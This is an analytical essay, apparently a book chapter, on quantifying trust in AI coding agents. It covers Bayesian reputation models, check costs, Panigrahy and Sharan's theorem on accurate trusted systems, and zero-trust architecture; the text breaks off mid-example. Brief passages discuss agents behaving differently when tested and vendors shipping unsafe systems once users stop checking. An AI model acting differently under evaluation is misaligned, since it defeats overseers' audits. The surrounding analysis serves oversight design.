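Belief comes in degrees, but the developer must still decide whether to merge the patch. The sociologist James Coleman treats such a decision as a bet in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, late on a Friday. He said he needed £200,000 within half an hour, or an Amsterdam shipyard would hold his ship over the weekend. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, with no contract. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and roughly what future business it might gain, but he had to judge the chance that the shipowner would repay.

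Let P be the probability that the trustee proves trustworthy, G the gain if so, and L the loss if not. Coleman's rule is to place trust if

P / (1 − P) > L / G.

It is easier to apply when written in terms of the failure probability, q = 1 − P. Relying brings an expected gain of (1 − q)G − qL, which is positive if G > q(G + L), or

q < G / (G + L).

Suppose a good patch saves the developer 1 hour and a bad one takes 99 hours to repair. Her threshold is a failure rate of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. An agent whose patches are good 98% of the time is not good enough, because in a hundred patches she would save 98 hours and spend 198 on repairs. For an internal script on which a bad patch takes only 4 hours to repair, the threshold rises to 20%. For the bank's login page, where a bad patch would take 999 hours to repair, it falls to 0.1%.

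Zahedi and colleagues add to the same rule a term for the loss from turning the agent down. If the developer has to spend half an hour justifying each rejection, merging is better whenever (1 − q) − 99q > −0.5, and her threshold rises to 1.5%. A guarantee also raises the threshold. Coleman distinguishes an adviser, who loses only credibility if his judgement proves wrong, from a guarantor, who loses resources. If the vendor agreed to cover 80% of the loss from bad patches, the developer's own loss would fall to 19.8 hours and her threshold, leaving out the rejection term, would rise to about 4.8%. The developer can therefore be justified in relying more on the agent under this rule even when the agent is no more trustworthy.

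The rule also explains when evidence is worth collecting. Coleman argues that trustors look for information to move their estimate of P as far as possible from the point of indifference. A developer whose threshold is a 1% failure rate has good reason to investigate an agent that seems to fail on about 1% of patches. If it seems to fail on 20%, a little more evidence is unlikely to change her decision.

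All three quantities are the trustor's own estimates, and other people can influence them. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes tell stories that make recruiting friends and family seem like a benefit instead of a drawback. Joining is then rational by the recruit's own estimates. A vendor that advertises hours saved and says little about outages would influence a developer's estimates in a similar way.

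A more basic objection is that people may not know the probabilities the calculation requires. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, notes that economists who treat trust as calculation assume that people can attach a probability to any future event. A developer may have no idea how likely a patch is to contain a security hole that someone will find next year. She can still use the rule in reverse, by asking whether she would be comfortable betting at 99 to 1 that it has no such hole.

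### How many clean patches are enough

To estimate q, the developer can start with a *prior*, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and revise it as patches succeed or fail. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If each patch fails independently with the same probability q, the chance of n clean patches in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, her revised belief in each value of q is then proportional to (1 − q)ⁿ. This is a *beta distribution*, and the average value of q under it is

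1 / (n + 2).

More generally, after r good patches and s bad ones, the expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses this formula to rate traders online. Before seeing any patches, the developer expects half to fail. After 98 clean ones she expects 1% to fail, which is exactly her threshold. The ninety-ninth takes the estimate below 1%, so she can start merging without checks.

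An auditor might instead want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The upper bound is the highest failure rate q that would still produce n clean patches at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1% therefore requires about 300 clean patches (exactly 299).

The two figures differ because the developer is using an average and the auditor an upper limit. After 99 clean patches, her distribution still gives a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the true failure rate is above 1%. The average is below 1% because the agent may also be much better than that. The average is enough for her if she cares only about expected hours, because her expected gain depends on q only through its average. The auditor wants to avoid approving a bad agent. An agent that failed on 1% of its patches would get through 99 in a row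 37% of the time, but through 300 only about 5% of the time. His bound also doesn't depend on a prior, whereas a colleague with a different prior could reject the developer's figure.

The number of clean patches the developer needs depends heavily on her prior. If similar agents have failed on about 2% of patches, she might start as though she had already seen 1 bad patch in 50, and 51 clean ones would then be enough. Zahedi and colleagues' approach can require even fewer. With the two models above, one failing on 0.2% of patches and the other on 10%, 24 clean patches bring the expected failure rate below 1%, because an agent of the worse kind would probably have failed by then. But this assumes that the agent is one of those two kinds. If it is a third kind, which writes good web pages and dangerous database code, she learns almost nothing about its database code from 24 clean web pages.

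With a uniform prior and one bad patch, the developer needs 198 good ones before the expected failure rate falls below 1%, twice as many as with no bad patches. The auditor needs about 470 patches in all. Both counts assume that every failure is detected. A patch with an undiscovered security hole is recorded as clean, so an agent can look more reliable than it is.

### What a check is worth

So far the developer has either merged a patch unread or written the code herself. She can also check it first. Suppose a check takes c = 0.5 hours and catches a share d = 90% of bad patches. She discards those, which saves the repairs but leaves her to write the code after all. Assume for now that the check never rejects a good patch. Her expected gain per patch is then

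(1 − q)G − q(1 − d)L − c.

| Failure rate | Merge unread (hours per patch) | Check first (hours per patch) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.56% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 2% | −1.00 | 0.28 |
| 6% | −5.00 | −0.15 |

At a failure rate of 2%, the check turns a loss of 1.00 hour per patch into a gain of 0.28 hours. At 0.1%, it takes more time than it saves. The check prevents an expected loss of qdL, so it saves time overall only if q > c/(dL), or about 0.56%. It also raises the highest failure rate the developer can tolerate from 1% to about 4.6%. Above that rate, she does better to write the code herself.

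With a uniform prior, these limits can be expressed as the number of patches an agent must complete in a trial, all of them clean. After 20, merging its patches with checks becomes worthwhile. After 99, the developer could merge them unread without expecting a loss, but she does better to keep checking until 177.

The figures for the check are estimates. If it also rejects a tenth of good patches, the gain at a failure rate of 2% falls from 0.28 to about 0.18. If it catches only half of the bad ones, the developer loses 0.51 hours per patch, and she would not know it if she believed the 90% figure. She also learns less once she stops checking patches herself, because bad patches that a reader would have caught the same day are now discovered only when something breaks. Her estimate of q therefore becomes less reliable just as she begins to depend on it more.

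Because checking costs something, researchers can use it to measure trust. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) had language models play an escape game with AI teammates. Checking a teammate's part of a password cost a coin, and a player who submitted a wrong password died. With a teammate who was always right, the four more capable models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, checked almost as often as its copy without memory, and did worst in every scenario where a teammate made mistakes. Almost all its deaths came from indecision, because the game eliminated a player at random whenever nobody submitted a password. The results depend on the payoffs Chen chose, but they match the calculation that checking a reliable partner can cost more than it saves.

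### Scores, reputations and opinions

Stephen Marsh's formalisation of 1994 was an early attempt to make trust something a program could calculate. Trust in another agent runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1, because Marsh regards total trust as blind acceptance. Zero covers both strangers and agents about whom the trustor is neutral. To decide whether to cooperate in a particular situation, an agent multiplies three numbers:

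situational trust = utility × importance × general trust.

It cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance.

With utility 0.5, importance 0.8 and general trust 0.6, situational trust is 0.24. If risk is 0.3 and competence 0.9, the threshold is 0.16, so the agent cooperates. The formulas have some odd results. Importance multiplies both sides, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the decision unless it is zero. Marsh points out that negative trust in a partner multiplied by the negative utility of a harmful outcome gives a positive score. A developer would also struggle to say what a general trust of 0.6 means, whereas she can compare a failure rate of 1% with her log of past patches.

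Counts of successes and failures avoid that difficulty and are easy to combine. In Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system, two teams that have used the same agent add up their counts of good patches and their counts of bad ones. The teams' reports must be independent, because if both include the same outage, that failure is counted twice.

A single expected value can still hide how much evidence there is. An agent with one good patch and one bad has an expected success rate of 50%, and so does one with a hundred of each. Jøsang's *subjective logic* represents the difference with an *opinion*, made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1:

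b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The first agent gets (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and the second about (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). An untried agent gets (0, 0, 1). The model can thus represent a trustor who knows nothing differently from one who has reasons for distrust.

Opinions can also pass from one person to another. Suppose the auditor's opinion of the agent is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the developer's opinion of the auditor's advice is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Jøsang's *discounting* rule multiplies the auditor's belief and disbelief by the developer's belief in his advice and assigns the rest to uncertainty, which gives her an opinion of (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). Her doubts about the auditor make her less certain about the agent but don't make her think worse of it, which seems right because unreliable advice about an agent isn't evidence against the agent.

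Researchers have also used the same mathematics to estimate how much a person trusts a system. *CRiDiT* (2026) starts with a questionnaire and then treats each recommendation that the person accepts or rejects as a piece of evidence. The questionnaire includes items on privacy concern and risk aversion but doesn't reverse their scores, so a more worried person begins with a higher trust score. People accept recommendations for reasons other than trust, a weakness in this kind of evidence that Baltes and colleagues identified in studies of programming assistants.

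### Trust that falls faster than it grows

The beta model weights successes and failures equally, but many researchers doubt that people do. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, describe trust as something people build gradually but can lose quickly. A model can represent this by counting each success w_s times and each failure w_f times, as *Learning to Lie* (2025) does, extending a model by Guo and Yang. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, a developer who has seen one bad patch needs 396 good ones, instead of 198, before her estimate of the failure rate falls below 1%.

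In *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2025) model the asymmetry as a difference in speed. Trust rises at a rate of about 0.10 after cooperation and falls at a rate of about 0.30 after violations. The model also keeps a separate record of past violations, which limits how far trust can recover. Pant and Yu designed it for organisations that cooperate and compete at once, and compared it with the history of the Renault-Nissan alliance.

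In a simplified version, trust runs from 0 to 1. Each good patch closes a tenth of the gap between current trust and 1, and each bad patch removes three tenths of current trust. If a developer's trust is 0.8, one failure lowers it to 0.56, and she needs eight good patches to return to 0.8. With an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, her trust will average about 0.97, but a failure will lower it from nearly 1 to about 0.7, and it will take 33 good patches in a row to bring it back above 0.99. If she treats her trust as a probability of success, she will slightly overestimate the agent about 70% of the time and greatly underestimate it just after each failure.

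In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged AI systems that reported their confidence. When the AI was overconfident, people revised their baseline trust more after errors (a fitted rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). In another condition, they revised it more after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). People seem to have learned more from whichever outcome was more informative about that AI, so a fixed ratio of three to one may fit only some situations.

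Trust can still rise overall even when failures count for more than successes. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success, but with robots that succeeded 90% of the time, total losses of trust were only 13% of total gains. The paper attributes this to the rarity of failures. That can't be the whole explanation, because losses were only 53% of gains even for robots that failed 70% of the time. Something else in the simulation must have limited the losses.

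The timing of failures also matters, but a model that only counts failures cannot represent it. In Chen's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate who had failed in two consecutive early games, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart. Chen treats this as a departure from what evidence-counting would predict. It may still be sensible for a trustor who allows for the possibility that a teammate has changed, since two failures close together could be a sign of that.

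### The premise behind the numbers

All these estimates assume that future cases resemble past ones and that the trustee does not choose when to fail. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) state the first assumption in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, where they note that the beta model gives each trustee a single, unchanging probability of success. This assumption can fail for a coding agent if the vendor replaces the underlying model or the developer switches from building web pages to working on databases.

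A common remedy is to let old evidence fade by multiplying the existing counts by a factor λ below 1 each time a new result arrives. ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with λ = 0.5. After five successes followed by one failure, the ordinary beta model still gives a 75% chance of another success, while the fading version gives just under 50%. But fading also limits how much the trustor can learn, because the total weight of past results can never exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, that is ten patches' worth of evidence, so even an endless run of clean patches leaves the expected failure rate above 8%. With λ = 0.99, the developer can get below her 1% threshold, but she needs 390 clean patches instead of the 99 she would need without fading. It is therefore hard to get an estimate that both responds quickly to change and is precise enough for high stakes.

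ElSalamouny and colleagues use *hidden Markov models* as a more principled alternative. The trustee has several internal states, each with its own success rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities that the trustor can try to infer. In one of their examples, the trustee has a 1% chance of leaving its good state at each step, and it fails 95% of the time in its bad state. After a long clean record, the agent is probably in its good state, but the risk that its next patch fails cannot be much lower than the risk of a switch.

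These models allow the trustee to change, but not in response to what the trustor believes. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The better their ratings, the more they could gain by cheating, so the ratings that made them look trustworthy also made the fraud possible.

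An AI system's vendor may be the one that makes this choice. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model repeated dealings between users and the companies that create AI systems. A creator earns b in each round that a user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs c, and an unsafe system brings a penalty v. If users never check, the creator earns b − c per round from a safe system and b − v from an unsafe one, so the unsafe system earns more whenever v is less than c. If users check every round, they leave after the first unsafe round, and the creator earns b − v only once. With b = 4, c = 1, no penalty and ten rounds, a safe system earns an average of 3 per round, while an unsafe one earns 4 if users never check and 0.4 if they always do.

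The failure rate in this model depends on how much users check, which the earlier calculation treated as fixed. When creators build safe systems, users who skip checking do better, but as more users skip it, unsafe systems become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used systems last only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and it remains practical for users to check at least occasionally. A user who checks three rounds, sees nothing wrong, and then checks one round in ten does about an eighth as much checking over a hundred rounds as one who checks every round.

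This changes when a check is worthwhile for the developer. At a failure rate of 0.1%, reading every patch takes her 0.41 hours more than it saves, but if the vendor keeps the rate that low only because customers read patches, stopping could raise it. Similarly, the auditor's 300 clean patches bound the failure rate only under the conditions of his trial, so an agent that behaved differently when tested could pass with any failure rate in use. A probability estimated from ordinary cases also does not provide a worst-case guarantee, which would have to hold even if the trustee chose when to fail.

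## Trust as the assumption that a system makes no false claims

A developer can use a failure rate to estimate how often her AI agent will write a bad patch, but the rate doesn't guarantee that any particular patch is good. If the agent reports that a loop in the payment system always finishes, she may want to rely on that report as she would on a theorem. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; revised 2026) defines trust as the assumption that the system never makes a false claim, which would let her do this. The paper proves that if a system never makes a false claim and people assume that it never does, there are problems that those people can solve and the system cannot.

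### Accurate, trusted and human-level

In this model, a system receives an instance of a task and either answers or abstains, for example by printing "don't know".

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes. If it makes random choices, any answer that it has a non-zero chance of giving must be correct.
- A group H *trusts* a system if every member of H assumes that it is accurate.
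- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has a non-zero chance of solving that instance too.

The theorem states that a system which is accurate, and which some group trusts, cannot be human-level.

A single false claim in a million violates accuracy, but a system that always prints "don't know" satisfies it. Accuracy also applies only to claims, so an agent that writes a bad patch can still satisfy it by declining to say whether the patch is good. The human-level standard is instead strict about omissions, since a system fails it by missing a single instance that a person can prove.

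In Jacovi and Miller's terms, this assumption is trust in one contract, "make no false claims", without their conditions about vulnerability and warrant. Panigrahy and Sharan allow the assumption to rest on proofs, tests or both, and note that people can be wrong to make it. A system can also be accurate even if nobody can establish that it is.

### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a positive number until it turns negative runs forever, at least on an ideal machine with unlimited memory. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after an hour might stop later or never.

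Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If such an algorithm D existed, someone could write a program Q that takes the text of a program P and uses D to check whether P halts when given its own text. Q loops forever if D's answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When Q is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts. D is therefore wrong about Q, so no such algorithm exists.

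A system that may abstain avoids the contradiction. Turing's theorem implies that it must leave some question unanswered. Panigrahy and Sharan add that someone else knows the answer to such a question, which Turing's theorem alone does not imply.

### A program that consults the system about itself

Take a system A that makes no random choices and always produces an output in finite time. Let G be the following program. (Programmers have a standard technique for giving a program access to its own text, so G can pass itself to A.)

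1. Ask A whether G halts.
2. If A answers "halts", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

The proof is short.

1. Suppose A answers "halts". Then G loops forever, so the answer is false.
2. An accurate system gives no false answers, so an accurate A does not answer "halts".
3. A always produces some output, so it must print "does not halt" or "don't know". In either case G stops.
4. So G halts. "Does not halt" would therefore be false as well, and an accurate A has to print "don't know".

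Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and conclude that G halts. A cannot give the same answer, because G would not halt if A gave it.

In this simple case, though, trust matters less than the theorem suggests, because a person can just run G. If G stops, the run proves that it halts, whatever the person thinks of A. An accurate system of this kind therefore falls short of the human-level standard whether or not anybody trusts it. The paper doesn't draw this consequence, but it follows directly from the proof. An auditor could also run G as an easy test of an agent. If the agent answers "halts", it is not accurate, but if it prints "don't know", the auditor learns nothing about its other answers.

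### Systems that may never answer

The argument fails if A can run forever. Suppose a system with no time limit runs every program it receives and answers "halts" when the program stops. It never makes a false claim. But when it receives G, it runs G, which calls the system on G, which runs G again, and so on. The system never answers and G never stops, so someone who had "proved" that G halts would be wrong. Random choices cause a different problem, because A might abstain on one run and answer on the next.

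Panigrahy and Sharan deal with both by having the program inspect a record of A's computation instead of running A. An *execution trace* lists every step that A takes on an input, including the results of any random choices. Their program, here called G*, receives a program P and a supposed trace T.

1. Check that each step in T is one that A could take when given P. If not, stop.
2. Check whether T ends with the verdict that P halts on every input. If not, stop.
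3. If it does, and P accepts inputs of this form, run P on the pair (P, T). Output the word "Not" followed by whatever P outputs.

Suppose A is accurate. The two checks always finish, because T has finitely many steps. G* runs P only if A could have reached the verdict that P halts on every input. Since A is accurate, P does halt, so the third step finishes too. G* therefore halts on every input.

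Suppose A could reach this verdict about G* itself, and let T* be a trace that records it. When G* runs on the pair (G*, T*), both checks succeed, so G* must output "Not" followed by its own output on that pair. No output is the same as itself with a word added, so G* never finishes. The verdict in T* is then false, which contradicts A's accuracy. An accurate A therefore has no chance of giving the verdict, even if it uses randomness. The paper states this last step for any system, but the step requires accuracy, because an inaccurate system could give the verdict, and G* would then call itself forever.

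Trust matters much more here than in the simple case. G* has to halt on every pair, which neither a single run nor seeing A print "don't know" can prove. The proof requires knowing that whenever A classifies a program as safe from endless loops, the program at least halts on the pair that G* gives it. That is very close to knowing that A's positive answers are right. A developer who assumes that A is accurate can therefore easily show that G* always halts, but there is no obvious way to show it without that assumption.

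### Plans, networks and probabilities

Let R be a program that stops if A answers "R does not halt", and loops forever otherwise. If A makes no false claims, it can't give that answer, because R would then stop. So R runs forever, and people who trust A can prove it.

This gives a result about *planning*, the task of finding a sequence of moves from a start state to a goal state or showing that there is none. Suppose each state is a snapshot of R as it runs, each move carries out one step of R, and the goal is any state in which R has stopped. Then no plan reaches the goal, and people who trust A have a short proof of this, but A cannot report that there is no plan. For systems that always produce an output, Panigrahy and Sharan also construct the opposite case, in which a plan exists but A cannot report that one exists.

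A planning problem may have infinitely many states, but the trouble also arises in finite problems such as *graph reachability*, which asks whether a path leads from one point to another in a finite network. A system with enough time could always search the whole network, so the limit here is one of speed. This time, the program asks A whether the program will still be running after T steps, and stops at once if A answers yes. If T is a trillion and A answers yes after a million steps, the program stops a few steps later, which makes the answer false. To answer truthfully, A must work for at least T − c steps, where c is a small constant. The proof available to people who trust A stays the same length however large T is.

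The argument also applies to properties other than halting, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state, so it is one reason there are limits on certifying programs in advance.

The paper also considers *calibration*, a standard that requires less than perfect accuracy. Suppose A makes random choices, always produces an output, and answers "halts" for a certain program with probability p. A is calibrated if the program, which may also make random choices, halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt", and A may still abstain every time. The self-referring program now calls A on itself repeatedly to estimate whether p is above or below one half. If p is not exactly one half, this estimate has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. The program loops forever if p seems to be above one half and stops if p seems to be below.

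| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

Only the last row is possible for a calibrated system. In that row, the program halts at least 99% of the time, and A never answers that it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, but their definition is slightly looser, since its tolerance of 0.25 would let A answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. The incompatibility still holds, because A has no chance of giving the right answer.

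### How much the theorem takes away

People can prove outright only that if A is accurate, then G* halts on every input. A could prove the same conditional. A coding agent could print the entire argument, add that it cannot give a verdict, and remain accurate. A developer who trusts the agent could then conclude that G* halts on every input. Her only advantage over the agent is that she may assume it is accurate.

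One can dispute whether that gives her a "provably correct solution". The theorem applies only to systems that are accurate, so her premise is true, but she may have no good grounds for believing it. The 300 clean patches that satisfied the auditor would not be enough, because accuracy is a claim about every possible instance. If she is 99% sure that the agent is accurate, she can be at least 99% sure that G* halts, but that is still not a proof. The theorem therefore has little bearing on people who estimate accuracy rather than assume it.

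The theorem requires only that some group trust the system, which has an odd consequence too. Suppose the developer assumes that the agent is accurate and the auditor doesn't. Only the developer then has a proof the agent cannot match. If the developer's proof counts, one person's correct assumption is enough to stop the agent from being human-level, although nothing about the agent has changed.

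The problems are also peculiar because each refers to the system that has to solve it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the system may become plausible as systems grow more general. A build script, for example, could well send code to an agent and act on its verdict. But G has to do the opposite of the verdict, and a developer has no ordinary reason to write a script that hangs whenever the agent reports that it will finish. An attacker might write one, but the agent would then print "don't know", and a reviewer would be right to reject the script for that reason alone.

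A second AI system could solve the problem that the first cannot. G* examines traces of A, so another system, B, can assume A's accuracy just as a person would and answer that G* halts. It is hard to see why this assumption would be good enough for a person's proof but not for B's. The paper also considers extending A to a new system, A′, that handles A's problem. But A′ has a self-referring problem of its own, as does any system made by merging A and B. The proof therefore shows that every system has some problem it cannot solve, but it doesn't provide a single problem that no system can solve. The gap is between a system and any outsider who trusts it, whether that outsider is a person or another AI system.

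### The older argument about minds and machines

Philosophers had long used self-reference to compare people with machines. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. The sentence amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence", which would be false if the system proved it.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that minds are not machines. He reasoned that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so there is a sentence that it cannot produce but that a person can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended versions of this argument, now known as the Lucas–Penrose argument.

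According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide agreement that such arguments fail. The usual objection, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem establishes the sentence's truth only if the system is consistent. A person who claims to see that the sentence is true must therefore first know that the system is consistent, and it is highly implausible that anyone could always know this for an arbitrary system. Lucas conceded that "there is no absolute proof of this". He answered partly that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, but an unavoidable assumption can still be false.

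Penrose's later version still faces the difficulty, but at a different step. It supposes that some formal system captures all of a person's reasoning, adds that the person knows this reasoning to be sound, and derives a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports David Chalmers's view that the claim to know one's own soundness is the weakest step. It also reports an example from Drew McDermott that makes that claim harder to defend. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

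Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from this tradition by making a weaker claim. They argue that people can outdo an accurate AI system that they trust, not that people can outdo every AI system. Lucas's critics found that his argument lacked the premise that the machine is consistent, and the theorem includes this premise in its conditions. The theorem is therefore sound where Lucas's argument was not, but it cannot support his conclusion, because it is compatible with people being machines themselves.

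C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can assert it consistently, but Lucas can't. Similarly, a program could prompt its developer to say whether it will halt, and loop forever if she says yes. She could never correctly say yes, while a colleague who trusted her judgement could prove that the program halts. People can therefore be in A's position, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they reason better than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

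Paul Benacerraf objected that a formal system equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence. This objection has less force against G, which only has to call A, without describing how A works. It applies again to G*, whose first step checks whether A could have produced a given trace. Writing that check requires A's code, which the customers of most commercial coding agents do not have.

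Lucas also anticipated the reply that someone could build a better machine. He answered that the second machine would have an unprovable sentence of its own, and so would the third. Panigrahy and Sharan say the same about A′, but in their argument each round requires a new assumption. People who trust A have no proof about the self-referring problem for A′ until they also trust A′.

Turing stated a rough form of the result before Lucas's paper. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", a remark collected in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. The newer theorem makes this precise and covers machines that may decline to answer.

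### Withholding trust

If the developer stops assuming that A is accurate, she can prove only that G* halts *if* A is accurate. She then has no problem that she has solved and A cannot, so the incompatibility no longer follows. The paper does not work out this case, so this conclusion is an inference from its proof. It does not show that a system could be both accurate and human-level if nobody trusted it. A system that makes no random choices and always produces an output would still fail on G, because she could run G and watch it stop.

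She also loses the ability to rely on A's ordinary answers, which is more useful to her than a proof about G*. Without the assumption, A's answer that the payment loop always finishes is only a report, and she needs some other reason to believe it before she can build on it. She could estimate how often such reports are true, which brings back the difficulties of the probability model, or she could demand a proof with each answer and check it. Giving up the assumption therefore removes a conflict that arises only on contrived questions, but it leaves her with extra work on every ordinary one.

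She might do better to assume only that A is accurate about programs that neither call A nor contain its code. As with the contracts discussed earlier, she can trust A in one context and not in another. She can still use A's answer about the payment loop, which meets both conditions. But G and G* each call A or contain its code, so she can no longer derive from her assumption the premise that either proof needs. She would have to judge which programs qualify, and a program could call A in a disguised way, so she would do well to apply the assumption only to code whose connections to other systems she knows.

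## Zero trust as continuous checking against a policy

A developer who assumes nothing about her coding agent's answers still has to decide what to let it do. The agent needs to read files, run tests and submit patches, and any of these actions could do harm. Zero trust checks each request to act against a policy. Security engineers developed the idea for company networks, well before coding agents existed.

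### From the network boundary to the single request

Companies used to defend mainly the boundary of the internal network. Someone who had logged in from inside could reach many files and services, and so could an attacker who got in. Communications of the ACM reports a test at a financial organisation in which Christopher Hadnagy's security team got from a receptionist's computer to the internal HR systems.

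In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against basing trust on network location. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust". Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Zero Trust Architecture*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They assume that an attacker is already on the network, so being on it earns no trust. A request from a laptop at head office must meet the same requirements as one from a hotel. The requester, or *subject*, may be a person or a program. It gets only the access its task requires, and clearance for one resource doesn't carry over to another.

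Rose and colleagues compare the area behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed security and so counts as trusted. They call this area an *implicit trust zone*. Zero trust shrinks the zone by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects, but some zone always remains, because a check happens at one place and time. Even their rule that access lasts for a single session allows the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently". The "zero" therefore describes the trust each subject starts with. A subject that passes the check receives some trust, for one resource and a limited time.

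Three components handle a request.

- The *policy engine* decides whether to grant it and logs the decision.
- The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the resource. It also issues any credential that the subject needs for the session.
- The *policy enforcement point* stands between the subject and the resource. It forwards requests for a decision, monitors the connection and eventually ends it.

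The policy engine draws on records about the subject, the state of its machine, the resource's requirements and reports of current attacks. It can combine these with a *criteria-based* method, which requires every condition to hold, or a *score-based* method, which adds up weighted values and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose identity has a weight of 0.4, the state of the machine 0.3 and recent behaviour 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8. An agent that scores 1 for identity and machine state but only 0.4 for behaviour has a total of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.82, so the engine grants it access. A criteria-based method that required at least 0.5 for behaviour would refuse it. A score-based method can adapt quickly to new circumstances, but it lets a valid identity make up for suspicious behaviour.

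The policy engine can judge each request alone or in light of the subject's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so only a method that considers history would raise an alert. Unusual behaviour is harder to identify in a coding agent because its tasks vary so much. If it reads 400 files in an hour, it may be stealing code or doing a routine reorganisation that the developer asked for.

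### Two models for AI

Laplante and Voas (2022), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed that people should continuously question and evaluate any critical AI product or service. They call this "a zero-trust or trust, but verify approach", although the two are different rules. Under "trust, but verify", an agent could merge its patch before the auditor inspected it, whereas zero trust would require the patch to pass inspection first. Laplante and Kuhn (2022), in *AI Assurance for the Public*, settled on "trust but verify continuously", with checks that continue after delivery.

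Constant checking adds overhead, a problem that Laplante and Voas foresaw, according to *Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022). *Communications of the ACM* describes the same problem in ordinary zero trust, where users have to prove their identity so often that their work becomes sluggish. For a coding agent, the overhead depends on whether a program or a person does the checking. Suppose a task involves 500 requests. A program that takes a millisecond to check each one adds half a second in total, but a person who takes 30 seconds over each needs more than four hours, perhaps for a patch that saves one hour. Checking every request is therefore practical only if a program does nearly all the checking, which means the policy can contain little that a program cannot test.

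Tidjon and Khomh offer two models. In their five-component *trust model*, a user or auditor trusts an AI system that acts in a trustworthy way and shares the trustor's principles. Their six-component *zero-trust model* does not assume either condition holds, and adds verification at each phase of the system's development and at each interaction with it.

The zero-trust model takes the enforcement point from network security but puts the policy administrator inside it, whereas Rose and colleagues group the administrator with the policy engine. The enforcement point handles traffic from the subjects it controls, so they can reach it more easily than the other components. If it also contained the administrator, an attacker who took it over could issue credentials as well as let requests through.

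Both models use twelve principles as their standards, including well-being and sustainability. Tidjon and Khomh took eleven of them from their own earlier study and added sustainability. They searched 100 reports published between 2017 and 2022 for keywords, using Excel, over three weeks. A keyword search can show that many organisations mention a principle, but not whether they mean the same thing by it, and it will miss a report that discusses the idea in other words.

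### One request from start to finish

Suppose the developer tells her agent to correct the dates on invoices, and the agent asks to change the company's payment code. NIST's components might handle the request as follows.

1. The agent presents its own key, along with a token showing that it is acting for the developer. The enforcement point in front of the payment code holds the request and forwards it.
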